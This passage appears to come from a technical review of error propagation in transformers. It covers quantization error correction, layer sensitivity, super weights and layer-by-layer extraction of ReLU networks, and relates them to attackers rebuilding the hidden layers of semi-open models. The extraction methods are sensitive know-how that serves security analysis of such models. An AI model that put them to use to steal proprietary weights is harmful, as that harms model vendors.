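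Errors grow large in some networks. *LoopQuant* (2026) covers looped transformers, which pass the residual stream through the same layers several times. The researchers rounded the weights and the vectors passing through two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, to 4 bits. On mathematics problems, relative error rose above 1.2 after the first loop, not far from the 1.41 expected of unrelated vectors. A looped model with a hidden layer might therefore be harder to recover than an ordinary one, since each pass would add the replacement's error again. But the experiment does not isolate that effect, because the rounding also added errors everywhere else in the model.

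None of these studies trained a replacement for a missing transformer layer and followed its error to the output. Rounding starts from the correct weights and changes them slightly, whereas an attacker replacing an unknown layer may have no weights to start from. The OPT experiment shows what happens to an error of a known size, but not how large an attacker's remaining error would be.

### The benefit of correcting earlier errors

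Quantization researchers have tested whether it helps to correct the errors a layer inherits from earlier layers. Correction would help little if those errors faded on their own. The tests change the target used to choose each layer's rounded weights. Let $X$ be a layer's input in the original model, $\hat X$ its input after the earlier layers have been rounded, $W$ its original weights and $\hat W$ its rounded ones. The usual method, GPTQ, chooses rounded weights that make $\lVert\hat W\hat X - W\hat X\rVert$ small, so it treats the inaccurate input as if it were correct. A corrected method makes $\lVert\hat W\hat X - WX\rVert$ small instead, so that the layer compensates for some of the error from earlier layers.

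*GPTAQ* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on Llama-3-8B with weights and activations (the vectors passing through the model) rounded to 4 bits. All four versions in the table first rotate the activations to spread out unusually large values.

| What the method corrects | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain rounding) | 9.91 | 65.5% |
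| The layer's own rounding error (GPTQ) | 7.80 | 67.1% |
| The inherited error | 7.97 | 69.0% |
| Both (GPTAQ) | 7.36 | 69.6% |

Correcting only the inherited error improved perplexity almost as much as correcting only the layer's own error, and it improved accuracy more, so the inherited errors persisted long enough to affect the model's results. With weights rounded to 2 bits, where errors are much larger, correcting both kinds reduced perplexity from GPTQ's 102 to 17.9 for Llama-3-8B and from GPTQ's 444 to 39.1 for Llama-3-70B.

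Arai and Ichikawa's method uses the same kind of target with an adjustable strength. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (Guo, 2026) reports that the method lowered perplexity in 53 of the 60 combinations of model, rounding method and precision that Arai and Ichikawa reported. The seven exceptions were all at 2 bits, and in each the model was already useless, with a perplexity above 1,000. Full correction was sometimes worse than partial correction. When GPTQ rounded Llama-2-7B to 3 bits, perplexity was 10.88 with no correction, 7.90 at half strength and 8.17 at full strength. Arai and Ichikawa blame overfitting for the worse result at full strength.

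They had also published a guarantee that correction could never increase a bound on the network's error. Guo refutes it using a two-layer network with one weight per layer. An inherited error can cancel the error that the next layer makes. If the inherited error raises the output by 3 and the next layer's error lowers it by 3, the output is right, and removing only the inherited error leaves it 3 too low. Guo also proves that, in networks without nonlinear functions, correction cannot raise the average squared error of the output if each layer's rounding error averages to zero whatever came before and correction does not change that error's typical size.

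Such cancellation seems to be rare in practice. Guo checked every weight matrix in the transformer layers of two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and Pythia-160M. Half-strength correction does harm only if the overlap between the new rounding error and the correctable part of the inherited error exceeds 75% of that part's squared size, and the overlap never exceeded 7%.

Corrections that worked on the text used to fit them sometimes failed on other text. Guo fitted them to 4,096 tokens and tested them on 2,048 new ones. The error rose in 11 or 12 of Pythia's 48 matrices, depending on the text. Recovery attacks may have the same problem, but Huang and colleagues trained their replacements on far more text.

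FT-all makes this kind of correction automatically, but it did poorly when Llama2-7B's first layer was hidden. The quantization results are consistent with this because those layers started out nearly right, whereas FT-all had to compensate for a random one.

Guo's experiments on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B also bear on the choice of training target. Under one rule, the strength of each correction was set by its effect on the output of the group of matrices being corrected, which resembles SEM. Under another, it was set by the loss of the whole network, which resembles FT-closed. On Llama-3-8B the local rule gave lower average perplexity, at 8.02 against 8.08 on Wikipedia text and 5.59 against 5.77 on a novel. On Qwen3-8B the whole-network rule did slightly better on both texts. Matching a layer's output is not obviously a worse target than matching the final answer, at least when the errors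 are small.

### Are the first layers more sensitive?

A layer can be sensitive without its errors growing. *SliderQuant* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used three methods to round single layers of Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B, and the vectors passing through those layers, to 4 bits, and measured the effect on predictions. Layers near either end of the model were usually more sensitive than those in the middle, and the first and last were the most sensitive. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

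Only a final normalization and the output matrix come after the last layer, so its sensitivity cannot come from errors growing through many later layers. Wang and colleagues found that the rounding error was much larger in the first and last layers, so the first layer's sensitivity may also come from a larger initial error. The result supports treating the first layer as special, but it does not fit a simple rule that sensitivity declines from the first layer to the last.

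Deleting a layer is a much larger error, since it removes everything the layer adds to the stream. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other single layer barely raised perplexity. The paper notes that earlier researchers had found the same exception in ResNets, image-recognition networks that also have skip connections. Sun and colleagues found a wider sensitive region in Llama2-13B, but they tested a different model and measured benchmark scores rather than perplexity.

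In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped adjacent ones in eight models. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. The researchers suggest that the earliest layers combine information from nearby tokens into vectors that represent words and phrases in context, and that later layers refine those vectors gradually, so removing any one later layer would do less damage. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models in the Qwen2.5 family, and reasoning models built from them, underuse their depth.

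If a model keeps 90% of its accuracy with a middle layer missing, an attacker could get a recovery ratio near 90% with a replacement that adds nothing. A high ratio for a middle layer may therefore mean that the model barely needed the layer, rather than that the attacker rebuilt it. A fair test would compare the rebuilt model to the same model with the hidden layers deleted. Huang and colleagues instead compare it to a fully hidden model.

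Deleting the first layer badly damages the model, so an attacker has to learn most of what that layer does. Hiding it would therefore be valuable to the vendor even if every later layer had a gain of exactly 1.

### Single weights that matter

The total size of a weight error can be misleading too. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, from 2024, reported that whether a model works can depend on a few individual weights. A feed-forward matrix in Llama2-7B has about 45 million entries. If one entry were 100 times as large as a typical one, setting it to zero would change the matrix by only 1.5% of its length, one sixth of the change that 4-bit rounding made to Qwen3-32B's matrices. But if later layers depend on that entry, the smaller change could do far more damage.

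Missing super weights could help explain why some attacks fail. An entry 100 times as large as a typical random one in Llama2-7B's attention matrices would be about 1.6. FT-all's updates are too small to produce such a weight, although many other weights might together have the same effect. SEM's much larger updates could produce one, so this would not explain SEM's poor results. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation for either attack.

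An attacker could not solve the problem by focusing only on these weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) tested fine-tuning that changed only the 100 to 8,192 largest of them, and found that it did not work. The weights may be necessary for the model to function, but the other parameters still have to fit with them.

### Recovering a ReLU network one layer at a time

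Errors can also make the next layer harder to recover. This happens in attacks on small ReLU networks, such as a 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov. The output of such a network has a sharp corner wherever a neuron's input crosses zero. The change in slope at that corner reveals the neuron's incoming weights up to a constant factor. Researchers call these rescaled weights the neuron's signature, and the attacker has to determine their sign separately.

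For a neuron in the second layer, the change in slope also depends on the first layer. Let $M$ be the first layer's weight matrix, transposed, and $v$ the second-layer neuron's weights. If all the first-layer neurons are active, the attacker observes $Mv$, again up to a factor, and must undo $M$ to find $v$. An attacker who has only an approximate copy, $\hat M = M + E$, gets

$$\hat v = \hat M^{-1}Mv = v - \hat M^{-1}Ev.$$

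A small singular value can magnify the error, as in the attack on a private classifier above a fine-tuned encoder. If $E$ has size 0.001 and the smallest singular value of $\hat M$ is 0.01, the error in the second layer can reach 10%. The attacker then has to use these inaccurate weights to recover the third layer.

Attackers therefore try to make each recovered layer very precise before relying on it. In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, improving the precision took up to 33 times as long as finding the signatures in models trained to recognize handwritten digits. The paper also showed that an attacker could skip this step or do it while recovering later layers.

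Inactive neurons cause a separate problem. When a first-layer neuron outputs zero at a corner, that corner gives no information about the weight connecting the neuron to the second layer. The attacker therefore needs enough corners that every neuron in the layer below is active in at least one of them, and finding enough takes longer in deeper layers.

*Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that earlier signature attacks had never succeeded beyond three layers. One ran for more than 36 hours without recovering the fourth. The paper attributes the failures to systems of equations with too few constraints and to a shortage of usable corners in deeper layers. After addressing both problems, the researchers correctly recovered the fourth layer of a network with 784 inputs, eight hidden layers of eight neurons each and one output. That network has fewer than 7,000 parameters, compared with 202 million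 in a single layer of Llama2-7B.

Little of the method applies directly to a rebuilt transformer layer. The Llama models use a smooth function instead of ReLU, so they have no sharp corners to find, and attention mixes the tokens before the feed-forward part acts on them. An attacker targeting a semi-open model also starts with exact copies of most layers, so does not have to recover them one after another.

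Inaccurate lower layers would still be a problem if the vendor hid two adjacent layers. The attacker could see what enters the first and what leaves the second, but not the vectors between them. A mistake in the first replacement would give the second wrong inputs to learn from, although training the two together could compensate for some of this. In the ReLU attacks, deeper layers are harder to recover because the attacker works upward from the input. For transformers, the claim is that earlier layers are harder to recover. This difference suggests that how hard a layer is to recover depends on what the attacker can already see as well as on how errors spread through the network.
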